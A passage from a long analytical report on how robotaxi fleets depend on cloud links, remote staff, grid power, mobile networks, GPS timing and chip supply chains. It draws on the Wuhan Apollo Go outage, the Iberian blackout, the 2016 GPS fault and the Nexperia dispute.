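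Press reports went further than the police. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a programmed stop on the spot. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken connection between the cars and the central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, but he was inferring this from so many cars having stopped together.

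Passengers' accounts fit a fault on Baidu's side better than a failure of the city's mobile network, because several people phoned the police or customer service from inside the stopped cars. But a "network issue" could mean failed servers, a failed connection to them or car software that reacted badly to a short interruption, and each would need a different repair.

On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised to publish the investigation's findings, but no cause was public five months later. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the changes it had made. The robotaxis were carrying passengers again by then.

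Other operators therefore can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness. Waymo withheld important numbers but at least described what went wrong, so a competitor can look for a similar queue in its own operation.

### The permit freeze and new rules

In April 2026 Chinese authorities stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. Three national agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety arrangements, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Baidu had to suspend its Wuhan service.

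The freeze also kept competitors Pony AI and WeRide from expanding, although their cars had not stopped and their existing services could continue. This was a reasonable precaution while nobody knew the cause, since other fleets might have had the same flaw. But it meant that one company's failure was a risk to the rest of the industry.

China resumed issuing robotaxi permits in some cities in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 23 July 2026). Momenta received one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. By 3 August, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes this as a cautious restart in suburbs with simpler traffic, and some users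 there waited a long time without getting a car.

China has also adopted its first mandatory safety standard for such vehicles, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to 唐 and 周 (2026), in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*. It covers Level 3 cars, in which a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 cars, which must cope without one under the conditions they are designed for. The cars in Wuhan did not stop in a safe area where they would not obstruct traffic. One of the standard's drafters told the state news agency Xinhua that a Level 4 car's fallback should aim to do this (唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*).

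According to 凤凰网, the standard's June draft also required the car to respond reasonably with its own systems, without relying on remote staff, if communication became unstable or remote help failed. This rule doesn't appear in Xinhua's two summaries of the final standard. Even without it, a car that must be able to reach a safe area will need a way to get there when the network is down.

Shanghai has set stricter local rules for test and demonstration vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial annotated list, says that since 30 October operators have had to send staff to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. They also need one remote safety officer per vehicle, or at least one for every three if the authorities approve. At one for every three, the invented fleet of 800 would need about 267 officers, far more than the 80 it needs in a blackout, but they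 couldn't help if the link had failed. The 15-minute rule is realistic for a single breakdown, but if 100 cars stopped at once, the operator would need nearly 100 people spread around the city, because each could probably reach only one car in that time.

Chongqing's new law, in force since 1 November, allows safety officers to take over a vehicle through a cloud platform. This gives a city another way to move a stranded car, but it would not have helped in Wuhan if the failure there was in the cloud connection.

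The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he has asked the national road safety agency to investigate and is working on legislation. His report focuses on where the staff are, which driving licences they hold and how quickly messages travel. For a mass outage, it would be more useful to require companies to disclose how often cars send requests for help and how many requests the staff can answer in an hour.

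### Should the car stop or keep going?

A car that can no longer sense its surroundings or steer reliably should stop, even in a traffic lane if it has no alternative. A car that has lost only its link is in a much better position, because its sensors, stored map and brakes still work. Several companies told Markey that their cars often pull off to the side of the road if they can't reach staff in time. The report points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place without help from staff.

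Smith has argued for four years that the definition of a "minimal risk condition", the engineers' term for a safe stop, should include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, and waits for advice, arguably belongs in Level 3 rather than Level 4. The dispute is partly about labels, but it matters because companies can operate cars without a driver on the grounds that the cars don't need one as a fallback.

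Continuing without a link also has risks. The car can't receive an order to stay away from a new fire. Police in San Francisco had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions where the traffic lights were out, and Waymo's recall eleven months later concerned junctions controlled this way. No public evidence connects the recall to the outage update, but a car that no longer requests help at dark lights has to interpret a police officer's signals by itself.

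Asking remote staff for help isn't always safer. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The companies had assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

| What has gone wrong | Can the car still drive? | Reasonable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The link to staff | Usually | Drive to a legal parking place; take no new passengers |
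| Traffic lights across a district | Yes, with care | Treat them as four-way stops; leave the district |
| A flooded road | Yes, but not through the water | Turn back and park on higher ground |
| Some of the sensors | For a short distance | Slow down and pull over at the nearest safe place |
| The main computer or the brakes | Barely or not at all | Stop at once with hazard lights on |

A car that has lost its link can't detect whether others have lost theirs, so its fallback has to be acceptable even if every car in the city does the same thing at once. Stopping in the lane is not acceptable on that scale, and pulling over is much better, but parking space can run out. If each car needs 6.5 metres of kerb, 800 cars need more than 5 kilometres, in streets where most spaces are probably already taken. Some cars should therefore continue to a depot or a car park reserved for emergencies, starting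 with the cars closest to one.

### Keeping a fault from reaching the whole fleet

Staged updates limit the damage from a defective release like CrowdStrike's in 2024. The operator installs new software on a few cars, watches them, and then adds more. If a fault appears on average once in h hours of driving, a trial with n cars that each drive for t hours has this chance of revealing it:

P = 1 − e^(−n × t / h)

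Ten cars driving for 24 hours each have only a 21% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 1,000 hours, while fifty cars driving for 72 hours each have a 97% chance. Keeping the old software version ready lets the operator switch back quickly.

Releasing an update in stages has two weaknesses. If the new version repairs a dangerous flaw, a slow release leaves most cars with that flaw for longer. Trials held on normal days will also miss a fault that appears only in a citywide blackout. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages, so releasing them in stages would probably not have revealed the problem. Engineers have to simulate these conditions to find such faults.

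Regional separation gives each city, or each half of a large city, its own servers, so one fault stops fewer cars. The reports from 31 March describe stopped cars only in Wuhan, although Apollo Go also operated in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so part of Baidu's system may already have been separate. The separation has to include less visible parts, such as the service that checks each car's login, because two sets of servers are of little use if both need the same login service to start.

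Waymo has four remote assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to the news site Futurism. If a storm closes one, the others can keep working. In San Francisco, however, the centres received too many questions, and spreading the same number of staff over more places doesn't shorten the queue.

Extra staff would help during a blackout, but paying 80 people to wait for one that may come once a year is expensive. A company could instead train other employees to help for a few hours. It should also reserve some people for the emergency services' hotline, however many cars are waiting for help. Sending one message to the whole fleet saves the most labour, but any mistake in it also reaches every car, so each car should still check traffic lights with its own cameras.

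Withdrawing cars early is cheaper still if the operator can foresee the problem. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and several stuck Waymo cars caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. Koopman had recommended something close to this. Reducing the fleet may have kept the jams smaller, but it did not prevent them, and a substation fire or an earthquake gives no such warning.

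Koopman wants Waymo to hold disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. In late 2024, a year before the blackout, a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans and scenario planning. Smith and the law professor Matt Wansley have called for planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and too few crews to retrieve the cars. San Francisco's transportation authority plans to use a federal grant to develop joint procedures with the companies.

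A useful drill would combine these problems, because they are likely to occur together. The operator could simultaneously switch off the link to some cars at a test site, send the remote staff many simulated questions and have the fire department call the hotline. It should then measure how long the last car blocks a lane. Waymo declined to give this figure for its cars in December 2025.

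## Electric power and satellite time

The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco affected Waymo's robotaxis mainly by knocking out traffic lights. A longer or wider blackout would also affect their data links and batteries, because backup supplies run out at different times.

| What loses mains power | When vehicles feel it | Usual backup |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | At once | Often none; some junctions have batteries |
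| Phone masts | Minutes to hours | Batteries, with generators at a few important sites |
| Charging depots | Hours later, as cars run low | The charge already in the cars |
| Data centres | Only if backup generation fails | Batteries for some minutes, then diesel generators until the fuel runs out |

Phone masts are the hardest stage to plan for because their backup power varies so much. In the UK, about 20% of mast sites have at least one hour of backup and 5% have at least six, according to *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025) by the communications regulator Ofcom. In Portugal, the batteries last between two and eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. A survey by the regulators' association BEREC (2023) found that national rules on emergency power also differ across Europe.

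Ofcom estimates from a model that about two thirds of people in the UK could still make an emergency call in a power cut of up to about an hour. That is far higher than the share of masts with backup power, partly because a phone can use any company's network for an emergency call. This emergency access doesn't cover a robotaxi's data link. Ofcom considers full data service the most demanding level of service to protect because it needs many more working masts than emergency calls do. It also doubts that net neutrality rules would let companies favour some online services, so a car's request for help could compete with video streaming for network capacity. Some alarms for elderly people already have SIM cards that can switch between networks. A robotaxi with such a SIM card could use whichever mast still had power.

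### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in more than 20 years. An expert panel found many interacting causes, including weak voltage control. Voltage rose quickly, and generators in Spain disconnected one after another. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade outlet.

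Generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage when the voltage leaves a safe range. This is sensible for one power station, but it can bring down a grid when many disconnect together. Similarly, a fleet of robotaxis can block a city's streets when the cars all stop for safety.

Restoring the grid took about 600 times as long as losing it. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that can start alone, build small separate grids around them and join these together. Spain had eight such "islands" by 15:30, although some first attempts had failed, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 Spanish time, just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, just under 15½ hours after it.

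The phone networks failed much more slowly than the grid. In Spain, small sites with little or no battery went offline within half an hour, and after two hours about 12% of users on the worst-hit network had no service, according to figures published by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. Losses then grew more slowly through the afternoon and evening as more batteries ran down. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* describes a similar pattern in Portugal, where the share of users without service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% in two hours, and to more than a third late that evening. This pattern is consistent with batteries that last two to eight hours.

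These figures come from crowdsourced phone data and count only users with no service. A connection too slow for video still counts as working, so the networks may have become useless for some vehicles earlier than the figures show.

Investment in backup power made a visible difference. The Portuguese operator MEO, which had spent heavily on batteries, did better than its rivals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025). Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025) reports that the regulator Anacom found emergency calls still worked where at least one mobile network survived, but access from fixed lines was severely restricted.

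Neither country had a large robotaxi fleet, so the effect on one can only be inferred. Dark traffic lights would probably have caused an immediate surge of questions to remote staff, just before the first masts failed. By evening, perhaps a third of the cars would have had no link, and none could have charged at a depot that lacked its own power supply.

### Cars that ran out of charge

On 4 July 2026, several Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge even though the grid was working. They were among dozens that stalled in gridlock caused by crowds leaving a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Waymo said unplanned road closures had added to the congestion. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that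 staff and firefighters needed several hours to reach and clear the cars.

An electric car uses little energy when it stands still, but a robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning keep running:

hours at a standstill = energy left / power drawn

If they draw 3 kilowatts and a full battery holds 90 kilowatt-hours, a car that enters the jam with 20% charge can wait six hours, and one with 5% can wait an hour and a half. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that one driver was stuck for two hours that night.

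A car with an empty battery can't pull over, so it has lost its safe fallback too. It needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. The operator can prevent this by calling cars in earlier. In the example, a car needs 12 kilowatt-hours for four hours of waiting and 5 for the drive to a depot, a total of 17 kilowatt-hours, or about a fifth of the battery. Keeping that much in reserve means that cars spend more time charging and less time carrying passengers on every normal day.

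### Why networks need precise time

Phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges all compare events in different places, so their clocks have to agree. *An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems* (Lombardi, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists how closely they must agree. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| Use | Largest tolerable clock error | Effect of a larger error |
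|---|---|---|
| 4G and 5G phone networks | About 1 µs; up to 10 µs in some | Masts interfere with each other |
| Locating a fault on a power line | 0.1 to 1 µs | Repair crews go to the wrong tower |
| Comparing the state of a grid at distant points | 26.5 µs; 2.6 µs recommended | Operators get a false picture of the grid |
| High-frequency share trading in the EU | 100 µs | Auditors can't establish which order came first |
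| Automated share orders in the US | 50,000 µs | The same |

In many newer phone networks, masts and phones take turns to transmit on the same frequency, so a mast whose clock is wrong may transmit while a neighbouring mast is receiving. Older GSM networks need an accurate frequency but don't need synchronised clocks.

Grid operators use time to compare the alternating current at different places. The current in North America completes 60 cycles a second, and the angle between the waves at two points helps to show how power is flowing and whether the grid is under strain. A clock error distorts that angle:

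angle error in degrees = 360 × 60 × clock error in seconds

An error of 26.5 µs gives 0.57 degrees, which by itself uses up the 1% total error that the measurement standard allows.

Precise time also helps crews find a damaged line. A fault sends an electrical pulse towards both ends at nearly the speed of light, c. If the line has length L and the pulse reaches the two ends at times t₁ and t₂, the distance from the first end is:

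distance = (L + c × (t₁ − t₂)) / 2

A clock error of one microsecond shifts the estimated location of a power-line fault by 150 metres, which is just enough to identify the wrong tower when towers are 300 metres apart.

Most of these systems get their time from GPS receivers, which calculate it along with their position. A GPS-disciplined clock compares this time with a local oscillator, usually a quartz crystal, and keeps adjusting the oscillator's frequency to match. Nearly all such clocks are within 1 µs of the correct time without calibration. Lombardi estimates that American phone networks contain between 350,000 and a million of them. Equipment makers wrote many timing standards around what GPS could supply, which helps explain why few alternatives meet them.

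### How long a local clock lasts

When the satellite signal stops, the local clock carries on alone, and its error grows:

time error = frequency error × time elapsed

A clock that runs fast by one part in 100 billion gains 0.86 µs a day. Its frequency also changes slowly with age and temperature, so the error usually grows faster than that.

In one test described by Lombardi, a rubidium atomic clock stayed within 1 µs for about 73 hours after engineers disconnected its antenna, and was off by 5 µs by about 110 hours. A caesium clock that had been carefully adjusted beforehand was still within 0.3 µs after about eight months, but caesium clocks are too large and expensive to put at every mast. Both results are single examples. The Royal Academy of Engineering gives a range of days to months for rubidium, depending on the error a user can accept. Three days is a better guide for a phone network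 that needs 1 µs.

A local clock also needs electricity, so a rubidium clock that can keep time for three days will run for only an hour in a power cut if the mast's battery lasts an hour.

### The GPS fault of January 2016

On 25 January 2016, the US Air Force retired SVN 23, the 25-year-old GPS satellite whose clock had drifted in January 2004. According to Curry (2016), in *SVN 23*, the satellite was still on a list that the ground software used to find a reference date. With the satellite gone, the software fell back to January 1980. It then multiplied a drift rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ by 36 years (about 1.14 billion seconds) instead of a few days, which produced an error of 13.7 µs.

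The error was in the data that receivers use to convert GPS time to UTC, the world's standard for civil time:

GPS time − UTC = whole leap seconds + A₀ + A₁ × (t − t₀)

Here A₀ is a small offset, A₁ is its rate of change, t is the current time and t₀ is the data's reference time. In the faulty data, A₀ was −13.7 µs and t₀ was in May 2014, 625 days earlier. Over that period the last term came to +0.7 µs. Clocks that used the whole formula were wrong by 13.0 µs, and clocks that ignored the last term were wrong by 13.7 µs.

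Fifteen satellites, half the constellation, broadcast the faulty data. According to *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, the first satellite began doing so at 23:26 UTC, and engineers corrected the last one at 13:11 the next day. The operators learned of the problem from users and confirmed it at 07:49, three minutes after the fifteenth satellite began broadcasting the error.

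Receivers calculate positions entirely in GPS time, which was correct, and use the conversion to UTC only afterwards, to display or pass on the time. A 13 µs error in the timing of one satellite's signal would have made the measured distance to that satellite wrong by 3.9 kilometres, the distance light travels in that time. The same error shared by every satellite would have done little harm to positions, because the receiver would have treated it as an error in its own clock and the satellites move only about 5 centimetres in 13 µs.

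Time users fared worse, with many thousands of GPS-controlled clocks showing the wrong time, according to *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017). BBC digital radio was disrupted because neighbouring transmitters share a frequency and must send the same signal in step. By the limits in the table, the 13 µs error was also too large for phone masts, and it could have made a power line fault appear almost 2 kilometres from its true location. For comparing the state of the grid, the error was about half the maximum allowed but five times the recommended limit. It was well within the limits for share trading.

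Receivers could have rejected the faulty data. Such data is normally valid for six days, and this set had expired in May 2014. Some receivers checked the date and ignored the data, but others used it. Kovach and colleagues calculated that every user in the world could also receive correct data from at least one other satellite throughout the fault.

At the Metsähovi observatory in Finland, the time given by three of four GPS receivers jumped by 13 µs, at different moments. The monitoring system's designers had assumed that GPS time would be correct, so the system raised a false alarm about the observatory's atomic clocks. It missed the first jump because it checked only one of the four receivers. Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues (2016), in *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016*, report that the observatory now checks all four.

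Curry's company, which supports timing equipment, received calls from network operators for more than a day. One global fixed-line network generated nearly 2,500 alarms, and about 40 of its units had to rely on their local clocks because they had no other time source. A British mobile operator with rubidium clocks and time feeds through its network had no problems. Two others took backup time from another phone company, which helps only if that company's time doesn't come from the same satellites.

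A robotaxi would hardly have been affected directly, because at 30 metres a second it moves only 0.4 millimetres in 13 µs. The risk to it comes through the phone network.

### How far could a failure spread?

Power, communications and time signals can depend on one another. Grid operators use data links to control substations and direct repair crews. Those links need electricity, and both the grid and the phone network may get their time signals from satellites. A failure in one could therefore slow the repair of another.

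The evidence that blackouts disable phone networks is strong, since analysts could track the outages hour by hour in Spain and Portugal. The evidence that phone network failures disrupt the power grid is weaker. All the main causes that ENTSO-E lists for the Iberian blackout lie within the power system. Grid operators also commonly have their own communications networks with longer-lasting backup power, which makes a phone network failure less likely to affect the grid.

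Lost communications could still make a blackout longer. Suppose repairs would take six hours with working phones, but crews work at half speed without them. If the phone masts keep working for four hours, the remaining two hours of work take four, and the blackout lasts eight hours. If the masts keep working for only one hour, the blackout lasts eleven. In this invented example, losing the phones delays the repairs but doesn't prevent crews from finishing them.

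Losing satellite time is unlikely to cause a blackout on its own. An industry task force quoted by Lombardi concluded in 2017 that GPS disruptions make grid operations harder and more expensive "but do not kill" them. Poor timekeeping slowed the investigation of the August 2003 North American blackout because the clocks on many recorders did not agree, but it was not the root cause of the blackout.

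It is less certain how phone networks would cope without GPS. Lombardi concludes that they could not keep operating, but infers this from their technical requirements and the number of GPS clocks in them. Nobody has observed a national GPS outage lasting weeks. The 2016 fault lasted less than 14 hours and left half the satellites broadcasting correct data, so it shows little about what would happen after the networks' local clocks had drifted.

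Predictions of wider collapse rest on models and expert judgement. In ASIS International's *Space Jam*, Dana Goward of RNTF, which campaigns for GPS backups, warned of cascading failures and said that the structures of these connected networks "are not known and may not be knowable". If he is right, nobody can rule out a cascade or forecast its course with much confidence.

### Longer batteries, better clocks and independent depots

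Longer-lasting batteries at phone masts would address the best-documented weakness, mobile networks' dependence on grid power. Norway requires two hours of backup, or four in rural areas, while Australia has a voluntary scheme for 12 hours at a limited number of sites. Switzerland has considered up to 72 hours. Ofcom estimates that keeping emergency calls available to almost everyone in the UK for four hours would cost about £1 billion, and that protecting data services would cost much more.

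Spain plans to require large operators to keep mobile networks running for at least four hours during a power cut, under a decree due by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Spain To Require Carriers To Keep Mobile Networks Live During Power Outages*. In the April 2025 blackout, four hours of backup would have kept masts running until about 16:30, well before the grid was fully restored. But about 90% of British power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, so a four-hour battery would cover most of them.

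Protecting fewer sites for longer makes more sense for rare, long blackouts. A Portuguese parliamentary group has recommended at least 72 hours of independent power for critical infrastructure such as hospitals, according to Lusa's *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy after a blackout* (2026). Portugal's energy regulator told the group that providing this power locally would be better than oversizing the national grid. Phone companies could provide the same backup at the masts that other masts depend on. Governments could also reconnect phone networks earlier. In Portugal, the networks have no legal priority when power returns, according to The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Internet and Phone Networks Caught in Power Grid Crisis*.

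Better local clocks give engineers longer to repair a satellite fault or find a jammer. They work best with software that rejects expired data and compares several sources before it corrects the clock. For longer outages, networks need a time signal from outside the satellite systems, sent through optical fibre or ground-based radio.

A charging depot's own power supply can be useful even if it can't run the whole fleet. If 800 cars each use 50 kilowatt-hours a day, the fleet needs 40 megawatt-hours, which would take a very large battery. A tenth of that could give every car 5 kilowatt-hours to reach a parking place, or keep 80 cars in full service for a day, perhaps for passengers who can't drive or walk far. A generator can extend this for as long as fuel arrives. An operator with two depots should find out whether both draw on the same substation.

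## Chips, magnets and batteries

A power cut affects vehicles within hours, but when deliveries of chips or batteries stop, vehicles already in use keep running. Factories run out of parts weeks or months later, and repair shops usually later still. This delay gives manufacturers time to react, but it also makes the dependence easy to overlook, because their stocks cover any short interruption.

A factory has to stop when the cut outlasts its stock and it has no approved substitute:

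days lost = (length of the cut or time to get a substitute, whichever is shorter) − days of stock

If the result is zero or less, the factory keeps running. Suppose a carmaker has 20 days' stock of a chip, supply is cut off for 60 days, and approving a different chip takes 180 days. The factory loses 40 days of production. A 60-day stock would have prevented the stoppage, and so would an already approved substitute that could arrive within 20 days.

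Operators that need parts only for repairs can go longer without deliveries. If a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis replaces 30 driving computers a year and keeps 15 spares, it can go six months without deliveries before it has to retire a car. After a year it would be 15 cars short. Stocks for small attack drones run out much sooner, because most of the drones fly only once and have to be replaced. *Building the Arsenal*, a Snake Island Institute study of Ukrainian drone makers' supplies, cites a deputy defence minister's figure of up to 200,000 such drones a month. A parts shortage would reduce the supply of drones at the front as soon as stocks of parts and finished drones ran out.

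### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes some of the simplest chips in a car, such as diodes, which let current flow in only one direction, and transistors, which switch it on and off. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech has owned it since 2018. Nexperia makes wafers, silicon discs that each hold thousands of chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. About 70% of its European wafers then went to China for cutting, packaging and testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China presses Netherlands to resolve Nexperia dispute as supply concerns grow*.

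The United States had restricted exports to Wingtech since December 2024. According to S&P Global, it extended the restrictions on 29 September 2025 to companies more than half owned by a listed firm, which included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. No minister had used the act since 1952. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gave "serious governance shortcomings" as the reason. The government later accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. In October an Amsterdam court suspended him and put an administrator in charge of all but one of Nexperia's shares. The government says it had no part in that decision.

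On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence. The Dutch order had not given the minister control over the Chinese factories. Li Xing, a Chinese professor of international relations, said the Dutch "only took over an office building", according to Reuters' *How Nexperia crisis disrupted auto supply chains all over again* (2025).

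Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October, 24 days after the export ban. The plant can build 200,000 cars a year, according to Assembly Magazine (2025), and Honda also adjusted production in the US and Canada. Nissan built fewer of its best-selling Rogue SUVs, and the German supplier Bosch cut working hours. Bosch and three other large suppliers were days away from halting some production when China let some exports resume in November, a person briefed on the matter told Reuters. The US and Chinese presidents had just met in South Korea. On 19 November the Netherlands suspended its order, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called this "a constructive step".

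Honda expected the chip shortage to reduce its annual operating profit by 150 billion yen (about $1 billion), according to Reuters' *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. That is about half of Nexperia's annual revenue. Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) reports that Honda also cut its global sales forecast by 280,000 cars, but the shortage explains less than half of that cut. Honda estimated the chip-related loss in North America at about 110,000 cars, according to SemiMedia. Most of the rest matches a cut of 165,000 in Honda's forecast for Asia, where competition had become tougher.

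### How a two-cent part stops a car

Nexperia (2026) says it ships more than 110 billion products a year, and its 2025 revenue was $2.04 billion, so its parts must average just under two cents each. That is a little more than the fractions of a penny Reuters reports.

Even a cheap part can be essential. A car contains hundreds of these components, spread across the small computers that control its lights, airbags, brakes and windows. A circuit board with one transistor missing may not work at all, and a car without its airbag controller can't leave the factory. If a car needs 300 kinds of part, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of running out in a given month, there is a 26% chance that at least one will run out that month.

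S&P Global puts Nexperia's share of the car market for these simple components at about 5% by revenue. Its competitors would have to raise their output by only about 5.3% to replace that. But Nexperia's parts are very cheap, so its share by number of parts is much higher, and carmakers need specific types of parts, whatever their total value. One European carmaker did not normally arrange alternatives to Nexperia's chips because they seemed so cheap and easy to get, a person at the company told Reuters.

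Finding substitutes was still easier than in the 2020–2021 shortage. That shortage affected many suppliers at once and included microcontrollers, which run software written for a particular model. Diodes have no software, and Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Onsemi, Rohm and Renesas sell equivalents that follow the same industry standards for dimensions and durability. Volkswagen avoided shutdowns by buying from another supplier, according to Mexico Business News' *Honda Halts Mexico Production After Losing Nexperia Chip Supply*. Honda had trouble because it relied on a single supplier for some parts.

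S&P Global called substitution "relatively straightforward", but carmakers found it harder. Suppliers often solder the chips onto larger components, and parts with identical specifications can behave differently in a vehicle. An industry source told Reuters that testing and approving replacements at the German supplier Hella could take up to a year. Both accounts can be right, because engineers can choose another diode quickly but need much longer to prove that an airbag still works with it.

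### One company becomes two

The November settlement restored some exports but not the old supply chain. Honda planned to close three factories in China from 29 December to 2 January and to suspend production at several sites in Japan on 5 and 6 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Honda to temporarily shut down factories in China and Japan*. By then the main obstacle was inside Nexperia, where the Dutch headquarters could not use the packaging plants in China and the Chinese unit could not get wafers from Europe. Nexperia says its Chinese managers refused wafers on normal commercial terms and withheld payments. Wingtech says breaking up international companies damages supply chains.

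In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into Nexperia and kept its chief executive suspended. Rechtspraak's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, describes the production chain as severely disrupted. Each side then started to build the half of the chain it lacked. Christa (2026), in *Nexperia-Streit lässt zwei Lieferketten entstehen*, reports that the Dutch side is expanding capacity outside China. *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026) reports that by July it could offer customers more chips each week.

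Nexperia's Chinese unit announced in August that it had rebuilt a domestic wafer supply after 330 days, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). This is one of the few measured times for replacing a lost chip source, but it makes replacement look faster than it is. The first wafers were trial production from July and August, and the unit expected its three main product lines to have a complete Chinese supply chain only by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. A newcomer would need longer, because the unit already had the packaging plants, the customers and years of experience with the products.

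Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in China in May for 8 billion yuan, and in August a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in five subsidiaries there. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nexperia's court-appointed officials are now looking for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Losing control of the five subsidiaries caused Nexperia one-off losses of $1.18 billion in its 2025 accounts, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

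Carmakers may eventually benefit from having two separate supply chains, provided they approve parts from both. For now, capacity is short. On 10 November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to products for AI data centres. A chipmaker may have reason to talk up scarcity, but Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the head of STMicroelectronics described the same shift among contract manufacturers and packaging firms. In 2025 carmakers could turn to Nexperia's rivals because those rivals had parts to sell. A similar supply cut today would be harder to absorb because data-centre demand affects all these suppliers at once.

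### Driving computers and Taiwan

The computer that drives a robotaxi contains some of the most advanced chips in the car. Few companies can make them, and the firms that design them mostly rely on two manufacturers, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. This was the position in 2025:

| Chip | Designer | Manufacturer | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin | NVIDIA (US) | Samsung | Pony AI's seventh-generation robotaxis |
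| Thor | NVIDIA | TSMC | WeRide's GXR robotaxi |
| EyeQ6 | Mobileye (Israel) | TSMC | Driver assistance in consumer cars |
| AI4 | Tesla (US) | Samsung | Tesla's current cars |
| AI5 | Tesla | TSMC and Samsung, as planned | Future Tesla cars |

Two fleets can therefore buy from the same designer but depend on different factories. Pony AI and WeRide are Chinese companies that use American chips, so they are exposed to US export rules much as American drone makers are exposed to Chinese ones.

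A stoppage in Taiwan would not halt car production immediately, because carmakers could use chips already packaged abroad, in transit or in their warehouses. With two months of driving computers in stock and one month in transit, a carmaker could continue for three months. It would then have to wait for Taiwan to restart or for another manufacturer to supply the chips. An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to process, so if the stoppage had ruined the unfinished wafers, deliveries would resume only about three months after the restart.

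Carmakers can survive short stoppages in chip production. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. But a blockade or a war could last far longer than any carmaker's stock of chips. Moving a chip from TSMC to Samsung usually takes more than a year, because it means redesigning much of the chip for a different manufacturing process, testing it and approving it again for use in cars. Tesla's plan to have both firms make its AI5 chip does some of that work in advance, but requires preparing the design twice.

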